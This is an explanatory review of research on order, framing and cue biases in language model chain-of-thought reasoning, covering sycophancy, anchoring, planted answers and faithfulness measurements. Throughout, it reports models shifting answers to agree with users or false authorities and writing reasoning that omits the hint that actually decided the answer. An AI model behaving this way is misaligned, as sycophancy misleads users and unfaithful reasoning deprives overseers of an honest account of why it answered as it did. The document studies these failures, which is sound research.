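# Order and framing biases in language model chain-of-thought reasoning: where they come from and how to reduce them

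## Step-by-step answers and what counts as a bias

Order and framing biases are changes in a language model's answer that come from how someone poses a question rather than from the question's content. They can be caused by the order of the answer options, the choice of words, a user's guess at the answer, or a number that happens to appear earlier in the text. They matter especially in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because people read that reasoning to check how the model reached its answer, and it often leaves out the feature that changed the answer. Some of these biases start with the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and others come from tendencies the model has before it reads any question.

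### How a model writes an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "The study found that". A model might assign 8 percent to "participants", 6 percent to "women", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text.

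The software can either pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. With either method, each token's probability depends on all the earlier text, including what the model has just written. A user's remark at the top of a prompt can therefore affect each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer.

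A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so if it answers immediately, it has only one or two tokens' worth of computation to work with. Writing out steps helps because it gives the model more computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. Users first obtained such reasoning by putting worked examples into the prompt or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".

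Reasoning models write a long chain of thought without being asked, because their developers trained them to. In some models, the user cannot switch the reasoning off. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set the reasoning budget of DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model to zero, and both still averaged more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning per reply.

Two training methods come up throughout the research on these biases. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with the responses they want, adjusting its parameters to make those responses more probable. The model learns by predicting the next token, as it did in its initial training on web text, but from a much smaller, chosen set of examples.

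In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grades can come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. For reasoning models, the grades come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

### How researchers put multiple-choice questions to a model

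Much of the evidence on these biases comes from multiple-choice tests, because a fixed list of options makes changed answers easy to count. Each prompt contains a question and several labeled options, usually A to D. One common source is MMLU, which has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects.

The quick way to read a model's answer is to compare the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its reply, and take the highest. This can mistake an ordinary word for a choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The slower way is to let the model write a full reply and then extract its choice. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) does this with a second model, which is instructed not to solve the question itself and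 which flags replies with no clear choice or several conflicting ones.

Chain-of-thought answers need the slower scoring method, which is to read the answer the model writes after its reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that first-token probabilities do not measure this written answer. A model that leans towards "A" in its first token may not choose "A" after several hundred words of reasoning, so a result from one scoring method may not hold for the other.

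### Bias, error and chance

A bias, in the sense that matters here, is sensitivity to a feature of the prompt that should not affect the answer. To measure it, researchers change only that feature and compare the answers. Kraishan used 30 short management scenarios, each in a control version and a treatment version with the same decision-relevant information. The treatment version added an irrelevant number, say, or described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Models answered on a numbered scale, ten times per version, and Kraishan computed

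s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that psychologists find in people. To take invented numbers, if the average answer on a seven-point scale moves from 3.0 to 3.6 in the human direction, the score is 0.1. A score of zero means that the answer did not depend on the manipulation. The score passes no judgement on whether either answer was a good one.

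Kraishan compared reasoning models with matched models (or settings) that answer without a reasoning phase. The reasoning models had slightly larger shifts in all four model families, but the pooled difference was only 0.031, with an interval that includes zero. The data therefore show no reduction in the shifts from reasoning, and no reliable increase.

When the feature being tested is a piece of text that points to an answer, researchers can delete it and use the remaining prompt, called the clean prompt, as the baseline.

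A model that picks the same wrong option with and without a user's hint has made a plain error rather than shown a bias, because the hint did not affect its answer. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, but warns that a consistent model can still be systematically wrong.

However, errors can affect measurements of bias. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines the flip rate, which is how often a model's answer changes when the options are reordered. An answer that changes must be wrong in at least one of the orders, so higher accuracy limits how often a model can flip. With K options and accuracy A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), or 40 percent for four options and 90 percent accuracy. On four-option tests, this limit has no effect when accuracy is 75 percent or less,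 yet flip rates in that range still fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.88. A lower flip rate may therefore mean that a model knows more, and a remedy that also raises accuracy can appear to reduce order bias more than it does.

A measure of bias should also subtract random variation. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each test three times, changing only the random seed. Almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than one point, but on one test with only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

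Overall scores can also hide changes on individual questions that cancel out. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared pairs of answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on the TruthfulQA question set. Two samples of the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time, while answers to two equivalent wordings did so 17.2 percent of the time. Only the 10.6-point gap is evidence of a wording effect. Even with greedy decoding, repeated runs of one wording differed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases.

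### Five influences

A cue is text in the prompt that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. For example, the user may write "I think the answer is B", or attribute that opinion to a Stanford professor. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested twelve cues on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using MMLU questions cut down to two options. One set of six cues changed the model's answer 35 percent of the time on average, and the other set 16 percent. Training is one likely source of this effect. Barolo notes that reinforcement learning from human preferences rewards an agreeable assistant, which encourages agreement with the user.

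An answer that appears before the reasoning can bias the reasoning toward it. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) inserted a wrong answer into the model's side of a conversation and then asked the model to explain its reasoning. The answer looks like the model's own earlier output, and no user endorses it. A number can have a similar effect even when nobody proposes it as the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Kraishan found it in all seven models tested.

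A framing effect occurs when wording changes an answer even though the question stays the same. The classic example from psychology describes the same outcomes as either gains or losses, and people's willingness to take risks flips between the two descriptions. The models in Kraishan's study also reacted to the frame, but in the opposite direction from people. Testing only for the human pattern would have missed this sensitivity.

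Order bias is a change in a model's answer caused by the order of the options or pieces of information in the prompt. Chua and colleagues asked a model which of two texts was better, then swapped the texts and asked again. Options have to come in some order, so no prompt is free of this influence, and researchers can only compare one order with another.

A base-rate preference is a model's standing tendency to favour one answer label, such as A or C. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured it in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* using multiple-choice prompts with no real question.

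Cues, earlier answers, wording and order are features of the prompt, and the prompt induces their effects. A base-rate preference, such as one for the letter A, is part of the model and is present on every multiple-choice question. Deleting a hint therefore removes its effect, but a preference for A can't be removed this way because no sentence in the prompt causes it. Reordering can expose either kind of bias. If a model favours A, moving the correct option from A to C may change its answer even if order itself has no effect, so a changed answer does not by itself identify the cause.

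### The biased reasoning rate

Chua and colleagues measure the pull of a cue with the biased reasoning rate: how much more often a model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it than when no cue is present. As a formula,

biased reasoning rate = P(wrong option X | cue towards X) − P(wrong option X | clean prompt)

The cue always points to a wrong option, so that a model cannot agree with it simply by knowing the answer.

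Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions and pick one wrong option for each in advance. The model chooses that option 12 times on the clean prompts and 35 times when the prompts include a cue towards it. The biased reasoning rate is 35 − 12 = 23 percentage points. If, after some remedy, the model chooses the option 15 times with the cue and still 12 times without it, the rate falls to 3 points. The remaining 12 wrong answers are ordinary errors, which a remedy for bias isn't meant to fix. These counts are invented, but Chua and colleagues report the same rates, 23 and 3 points, for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before and after they trained it to resist users' suggestions.

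Failing to subtract the rate without the cue can badly distort a result. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a cue from a supposed authority raised the rate at which three small models chose the wrong answer it named by 64 to 68 points, to close to 90 percent. The models already chose that answer about 22 percent of the time without the cue, partly because they lean towards early options, so the raw rate would have overstated the cue's effect.

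To measure order bias and the effect of the follow-up question "Are you sure?", Chua and colleagues count how often the answer changes and assume a baseline of zero. This design is weaker because it counts changes that would have happened by chance as bias.

### Faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. Nobody can check this by reading the text alone, so researchers test whether the text helps predict the model's behavior. Chua and colleagues adopt the definition that an explanation is faithful if someone who reads it can correctly predict what the model will do on other relevant inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the conclusion causally depend on the stated reasoning, and that the reasoning be complete before anyone relies on it for prediction.

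A model's reasoning can be faithful even when the model follows a cue. Hase and Potts have a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the reasoning gives the professor's opinion as the deciding reason for the answer, the prediction is easy, and the reasoning counts as faithful even if it was unwise to defer to the professor.

Reasoning that leaves out a cue that influenced the answer can mislead readers about how the model would answer without it. Chua and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5, without a cue, reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and chose option A. With a cue towards B, it argued that oil can break down and increase nutrients on balance, and chose B. Someone who read only the second argument would take it for the model's view and expect B without the cue too, because the text doesn't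 mention that the cue was the real reason for the answer. In the study's manual check of 1,040 answers that followed a bias, the reasoning never mentioned most kinds of bias, and GPT-3.5 mentioned the influence of users' suggestions in 4 percent of cases.

A hint's influence is usually spread across the reasoning, so a careful reader can't catch it by finding one suspicious sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that never mentioned the hint it was written under and transplanted it, sentence by sentence, onto the same question without the hint. As more sentences were transplanted, the share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, which suggests that the hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The hint also made the model less likely to go back over its steps, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in reasoning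 written under a hint.

Written explanations can still help predict a model's answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict the answers of 18 models on slightly altered cases, first without and then with the original explanation. The explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the predictors' initial accuracy and a perfect score. The conclusion held when chains of thought replaced the explanations written for users.

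A model can still contradict the principle it gives for its answer. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

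## Hints, opinions and arguments supplied by the user

A model follows a cue when it moves towards the option the cue names, compared with its answer on the clean prompt. If the cue expresses the user's own view, researchers usually call the behavior sycophancy, a word that also covers flattery and other unwanted ways of seeking approval. Cues differ in the information they give the model, which affects how strongly they influence its answer and how unreasonable it is to follow them.

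### What the different cues ask of a model

The simplest cue is a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B". The model can copy the letter from the prompt, but it has no reason to do so unless it assumes that the user knows something. To have a reason to follow a claimed majority ("90% of chemistry students chose option A"), the model must assume the same about a group, and with a claimed expert it must infer from a title that the answer is right. The prompt gives no reasons for the opinion in any of these cases.

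Chua and colleagues added an argument for a wrong option to the prompt, with the user saying they did not know whether it was correct. The model therefore has no user opinion to defer to, but it can still copy faulty steps from the argument into its own reasoning.

Other cues appear in the worked examples that users often place before a question. In one test by Chua and colleagues, the question appears earlier as an example with a wrong label, and the model can repeat that label. In another, a black square stands beside the correct option in every example but beside a wrong option in the final question. Here the model has to infer that the square marks the answer, which is true in every example. Of all the biases in the study, the wrong argument had the largest effect on GPT-3.5, with a biased reasoning rate of 67 points.

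### The original experiment

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models to reason step by step through questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added a cue that pointed to an answer. In one version, a user suggested the answer. In another, the correct option in all the worked examples was "(A)", and the models then wrote reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question. The models changed their reasoning to support wrong answers and did not mention the cue that had influenced them.

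Even a hesitant suggestion from the user can lower a model's accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked open-ended questions in which the user named a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". Accuracy fell for all five assistants, most for Llama 2 (by up to 27 percent) and least for GPT-4.

### Cue-following in models that reason

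Reasoning before answering usually weakens a cue's influence. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions with known answers, with and without a chain of thought. A Stanford professor's supposed opinion made GPT-3.5 abandon 77 percent of its correct answers when it answered immediately and 44 percent when it used a chain of thought. A chain of thought also lowered the figure for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 22 to 12 percent, but raised it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 16 to 25 percent. The professor's opinion mostly had more influence than the user's own.

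Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often reasoning models mention the hints that change their answers. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

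In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. On average, the hints changed from 20 percent of answers for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 40 to 90 percent, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 percent, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment.

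How often models are found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the standard used. For the professor hint, a method that first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "professor believes" counted 97 percent of cases as acknowledged. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 54 percent. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as if they had reached it on other grounds. Users who see only the final reply learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 88 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29 percent of final replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 and 0 percent.

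Cues also affect models that grade other models' work. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked such judges to pick which of two responses people had preferred and to answer factual questions with ten options. They then attributed the wrong answer to a majority or an authority. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with the cue for two reasoning models and the related models that do not reason by default.

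| Judge | Majority, preference pairs | Majority, mathematics | Authority, preference pairs | Authority, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 → 25 | 56 → 54 | 54 → 57 | 51 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73 → 37 | 92 → 82 | 68 → 81 | 91 → 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 → 19 | 43 → 37 | 70 → 72 | 40 → 20 |
| R1-70b (reasoning, built on Llama) | 73 → 29 | 37 → 37 | 74 → 79 | 40 → 38 |

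A false majority lowered accuracy most where the judges had no fact to check, and a false authority lowered it most on technical questions. The reasoning models' accuracy fell somewhat less in most of these comparisons, but still fell a great deal. On history questions, which the table omits, the authority cue lowered R1-70b's accuracy by 32 points and Llama 3.3's by only 17. Small differences mean little here, since DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the same preference set without any cue was 70 percent in one experiment and 54 percent in the other. Accuracy unexpectedly rose in some cases under a false authority, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a citation may prompt the judge to check more carefully.

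Newer models have been harder to sway in simple tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no sycophancy on small sets of questions in 22 of 24 conditions. The paper's explanation is that the tests have become too easy.

Effects remain large in a more realistic design. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, on matters of opinion such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search. They were either summarized or left for the model to infer from raw documents.

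Across these conditions, 43 to 58 percent of answers took the user's side in cases where the model had been uncommitted without the cue. In all 15 models, the reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. These experiments usually use hints typed by a user, so they may overstate how often models' reasoning discloses influences from retrieved documents.

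### How the reasoning bends

Reasoning can arrive at a cued answer in two ways, and one is much harder to detect. Chua and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which option was most likely to produce stronger economic growth over time. The correct answer was D, investment tax credits, but an earlier example had marked C as the answer to the same question. Option C was a falling stock of capital goods (machinery, buildings and equipment used in production).

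In one response, the model wrote that a falling stock can indicate a decline in investment and is unlikely to produce growth, and that tax credits can lead to growth. It then answered C. This is incoherent biased reasoning because the steps do not support the conclusion, which a reader can see without knowing any economics.

In another response, the model wrote that a falling stock can indicate that businesses are investing in new and more efficient technologies, which raises productivity. It added that tax credits can also help, but less, and again answered C. This is coherent biased reasoning. The conclusion follows from the steps, but one premise is wrong, and readers need to know enough economics to reject it.

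Chua and colleagues read 971 chains of thought on MMLU questions. They often could not answer the questions themselves, but they could follow the reasoning. They found that 27 percent of all GPT-3.5's responses were both biased and coherent. Human raters who cannot check the premises may approve such reasoning, and training on their approval would then reward it.

Feng and colleagues found a different mix of patterns in three small open models. On questions with a right answer, the most common pattern was an abrupt switch, in which the text supported another option, or none, and then concluded with the cued one. Invented facts and calculation errors were rarer. On questions of opinion, the models most often listed the advantages of the cued option and left out the drawbacks, producing a one-sided argument that may contain no false statements.

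They also converted the models' internal states into answer probabilities at ten points along the reasoning, to estimate which answer the models favoured. In responses that ended on the cued answer, its estimated probability rose as the reasoning went on. In responses where reasoning led the model away from the cued answer, the text usually didn't mention the cue either. So when the text doesn't mention a cue, readers can't infer from that whether the model resisted it.

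A model's reasoning and final answer rarely differ in whether they are sycophantic. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, labeled reasoning and final answers separately for sycophancy, and the two rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The highest share of sycophantic reasoning followed by a correct answer was 3.3 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A check that only compares the reasoning with the answer would therefore miss most sycophantic responses.

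### Where the tendency comes from

One explanation is that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on human preferences. For each pair, it recorded which response had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness or agreement with the user. They then fitted a model of people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

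Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model that graded Claude 2's responses during reinforcement learning. The model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45 percent of the time.

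These preferences cannot be the whole cause, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Later evidence also suggests that the human preference for agreeable responses is inconsistent. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. It was often largest when the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one.

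Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the cause inside the models. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the position the model is working on. The researchers collected questions that a model answered correctly without a cue but got wrong with one, choosing the cued option. They ran each prompt without the cue and recorded each head's output at the point where the answer begins. Then they ran the prompt with the cue, replacing the outputs of a few heads with the recorded ones. If the correct answer came back, those heads had carried the cue's effect.

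Four kinds of cue changed answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: a suggested answer, a wrong example, an irrelevant fact about an option, and a planted earlier answer. With the four cues pooled, replacing eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the changed answers, while replacing eight randomly chosen heads reversed at most 8 percent. In two models, replacing heads chosen without using one of the cues still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the changes that cue had caused. The four biases therefore share much of their mechanism in these models.

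That machinery exists before any training on human preferences. Base models, which have only had their initial training on text, already followed cues when the questions came as plain text. They seemed immune to cues in chat format mainly because most of them could barely answer questions in that format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, a Llama base model followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Copying some of the base model's weights for these heads into a finished assistant barely changed how often it followed cues, so the difference between the two models must lie elsewhere.

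Gupta and colleagues compared versions of a model saved at successive stages of training to find out what later training adds. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In 12 of 13 comparisons, cues raised the probability of the wrong option more after this stage than before it. This stage rewards correct answers rather than approval, so human raters can't be directly responsible for the increase.

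They then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, leaving everything else unchanged. The result of a swap is the fraction

M = (cue effect after the swap − original cue effect) / (other checkpoint's cue effect − original cue effect)

so M = 1 means that the swap carried over the whole difference. For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73, in both directions and in both families of models tested (Tulu-3 and OLMo-2). The last stage thus seems to strengthen cues largely by changing where the model directs its attention.

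The controls make the location less certain. In Tulu-3, some randomly chosen sets of layers moved the difference just as much, which broke a rule that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. Those sets included a layer containing one of the important heads. A second round of controls, which avoided all the suspect layers, stayed below 0.3.

Most of these tests take the answer from the first token, before the model has written any reasoning. This is a larger limitation for the study of reasoning, because the tests show only how a cue affects an immediate answer. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned first, the share of correct answers it gave up fell from 84 to 10 percent on arithmetic, but only from 92 to 64 percent on knowledge questions. Reasoning protects an answer best when the model can recompute it from the question. The head experiments also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and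 the same heads had a modest effect when models answered in their own words.

### When following the user is reasonable

A cue is defined as giving no valid evidence, but a person's opinion often is evidence. Young's hints included a tag containing the supposed answer key, and trusting an answer key is normally sensible. Experimenters know that the cue points to a wrong option, but the model doesn't have that information.

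One answer is that a model should weigh the opinion like any other information. With two options, Bayes' rule gives

odds of B after the user says B = odds of B before × r / (1 − r)

where r is how often such a user is right. To take invented numbers, suppose the model gives B a 40 percent chance and the user is right 80 percent of the time. The odds become (40/60) × (80/20), or about 2.7 to 1, so B now has a 73 percent chance and the model should switch. If it had given B only 5 percent, the same opinion would raise that to 17 percent, and it should stay with A. A user who is only guessing should not move it at all.

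In tests by Feng and colleagues, models followed cues more often when their original answer was wrong, as one would expect if they were less sure of those answers. But Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, failed the clearest test of whether models consider how reliable a cue is. Gupta and colleagues gave it a cue in which the user suggests an option while admitting to complete ignorance of the subject and to being "almost certainly wrong". The model chose that option 71 percent of the time, against 14 percent without the cue. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 work by Atwell and colleagues that measured sycophancy against Bayes' rule and found that models move too far towards users' beliefs.

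The other answer is that the model should disregard the user's opinion. Someone who writes "I think it's B" and asks for help often wants a second opinion, and a reply influenced by the first is not independent. The user may then count their own view twice, once as their own and once as the model's. A judge's verdict is likewise of little use if it repeats what the majority supposedly thinks. Claims of expertise are also easy to make up, and a model that defers to professors will defer to false claims too.

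The right answer depends on what the user is asking for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so a model may accept a valid claim or respect a genuine preference. On a factual question, the Gemma result is unacceptable under either answer, and a model can report its own conclusion first and then say how far the user's view should change it.

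It may be hard to build a model that makes these distinctions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models between how readily they gave in to users and how readily they made useful changes in response to new information. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), giving in to pressure and revising an answer on real evidence relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma's attention to suggested answers by 90 percent, they removed 75 percent of the cue-following caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76 percent of the accuracy gained from correct ones.

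## Answers that come first: planted answers, numerical anchors and first guesses

An answer that appears early can affect the reasoning that follows, even when no user endorses it. Researchers can insert a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, or let the model answer and then ask "Are you sure?" A prompt can contain an irrelevant number that shifts the model's estimate of something else. A model can also form a guess as it reads the question, before it writes any reasoning. Planted answers, irrelevant numbers and early guesses tend to pull the final answer closer, while asking "Are you sure?" pushes it away from the model's first answer.

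### Planted answers

People often ask a model for an answer before an explanation. Chua and colleagues note that a model that answers wrongly then tends to produce wrong reasoning, even if it reasons correctly when the explanation comes first. Their planted-answer test reproduces this situation with an answer the model never gave. Although the prompt included a warning that the answer was not necessarily correct, GPT-3.5 still had a biased reasoning rate of 33 points. Training it to resist users' suggestions lowered this only to 25.

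Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without processing the question again. They used a very easy task, saying which of two numbers is even. When the model could see its own correct answer, it changed that answer 8.8 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed it 74.5 percent of the time, so it was still processing the question.

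The effect of an earlier answer seems to depend on whose answer it is. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city and then could reconsider. It changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced it with "xx". When the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, the two rates were nearly the same (33.2 percent visible, 31.3 percent hidden). A planted answer may therefore work because it looks like the model's own.

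Ownership probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that largely the same attention heads carry the effects of planted answers and users' suggestions. Gemma answered without written reasoning in these tests. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was also more likely to keep a visible answer, but the researchers could test it on only 150 questions per condition.

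### Why a challenge has the opposite effect

Chua and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 answer without reasoning and kept only the questions it got right. They then asked "Are you sure?" and had the model reason step by step to a final answer. It abandoned 50 percent of its correct answers. Some of these changes might have happened even without the question, since the model wrote out its reasoning only in the last round.

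A planted answer gives the model a specific option to justify. The question "Are you sure?" names no option but suggests that the model's current answer is wrong. Because that answer is still in the context, the model is also somewhat more likely to repeat it, so whether it changes its answer depends on which influence is stronger.

Kumaran and colleagues separately measured how Gemma's own first answer and another model's advice affected its second answer. In the second round, they gave Gemma the other model's supposed answer and accuracy. When Gemma could see its own answer and received no advice, it never changed its answer. When the advice opposed its answer, it switched 39.2 percent of the time if its own answer was visible and 85.0 percent if it was hidden. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing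 advice changed it only 1.10 times as much.

Gemma also gave weight to advice that was no better than a coin toss. When its first answer was hidden and the opposing adviser was right half the time, Gemma changed its answer in most cases unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent.

"Are you sure?" likewise signals disagreement without giving evidence. Kumaran and colleagues did not test that question, but if their result extends to it, it would explain why the same model can stick to its answer when unchallenged yet change it when challenged. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to criticism. But simple deference would also make models overreact to agreement, and Gemma barely did.

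### Numerical anchors

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary starting value on a later estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in people in 1974.

A number in a prompt is sometimes good evidence, so a test needs to separate the pull of an irrelevant number from reasonable use of a relevant one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, does this by presenting the same numbers in two ways. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a reliable reference source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. The anchoring index is

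AI = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. If the model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the index is about 0.18. Subtracting the index for the random number from the index for the reference source shows how much the model takes the source into account.

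Studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and that Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models that negotiated prices. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite chain-of-thought prompts and instructions to ignore the anchor.

Differences in confidence may explain part of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and were susceptible when they were not, whether or not they were accurate. If so, reasoning would help most where it gives the model a firm answer of its own, as a calculation does, and least on matters of judgment.

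### Does more thinking weaken an anchor?

Psychologists often attribute anchoring in people to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can correct. If written reasoning works the same way, a model that thinks longer should anchor less. Kraishan tested this on seven models from four families, using the 30 management scenarios described earlier, five for each of six biases. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, and the whole experiment took 12,350 calls.

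The score, as defined earlier, is the shift in the average answer as a share of the scale, and it is positive when the shift is in the same direction as the human bias. Kraishan also analyzed the score's absolute value, because a bias in either direction should shrink towards zero if thinking corrects it. The table gives the mean score for each bias, with p-values corrected for the six tests.

| Bias | Typical pattern in people | Mean score | p |
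|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | Choices depend on whether outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | Past investment encourages more spending on a failing course | −0.070 | .197 |
| Confirmation | Information that supports an existing belief gets more weight | −0.139 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of equal size | −0.586 | .256 |
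| Availability | Events that come to mind easily seem more likely | −0.035 | .256 |

Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with scores from 0.11 to 0.20, and the mean score was 1.89 standard deviations above zero. On an 11-point scale, the average score corresponds to a shift of about 1.6 points.

More thinking did not reliably reduce anchoring or the biases overall. For Claude Haiku 4.5, each doubling of the thinking tokens changed the average size of the six biases by +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable trend either. The biases grew slightly in GPT-5.1, but that test in effect compared no thinking with a little thinking.

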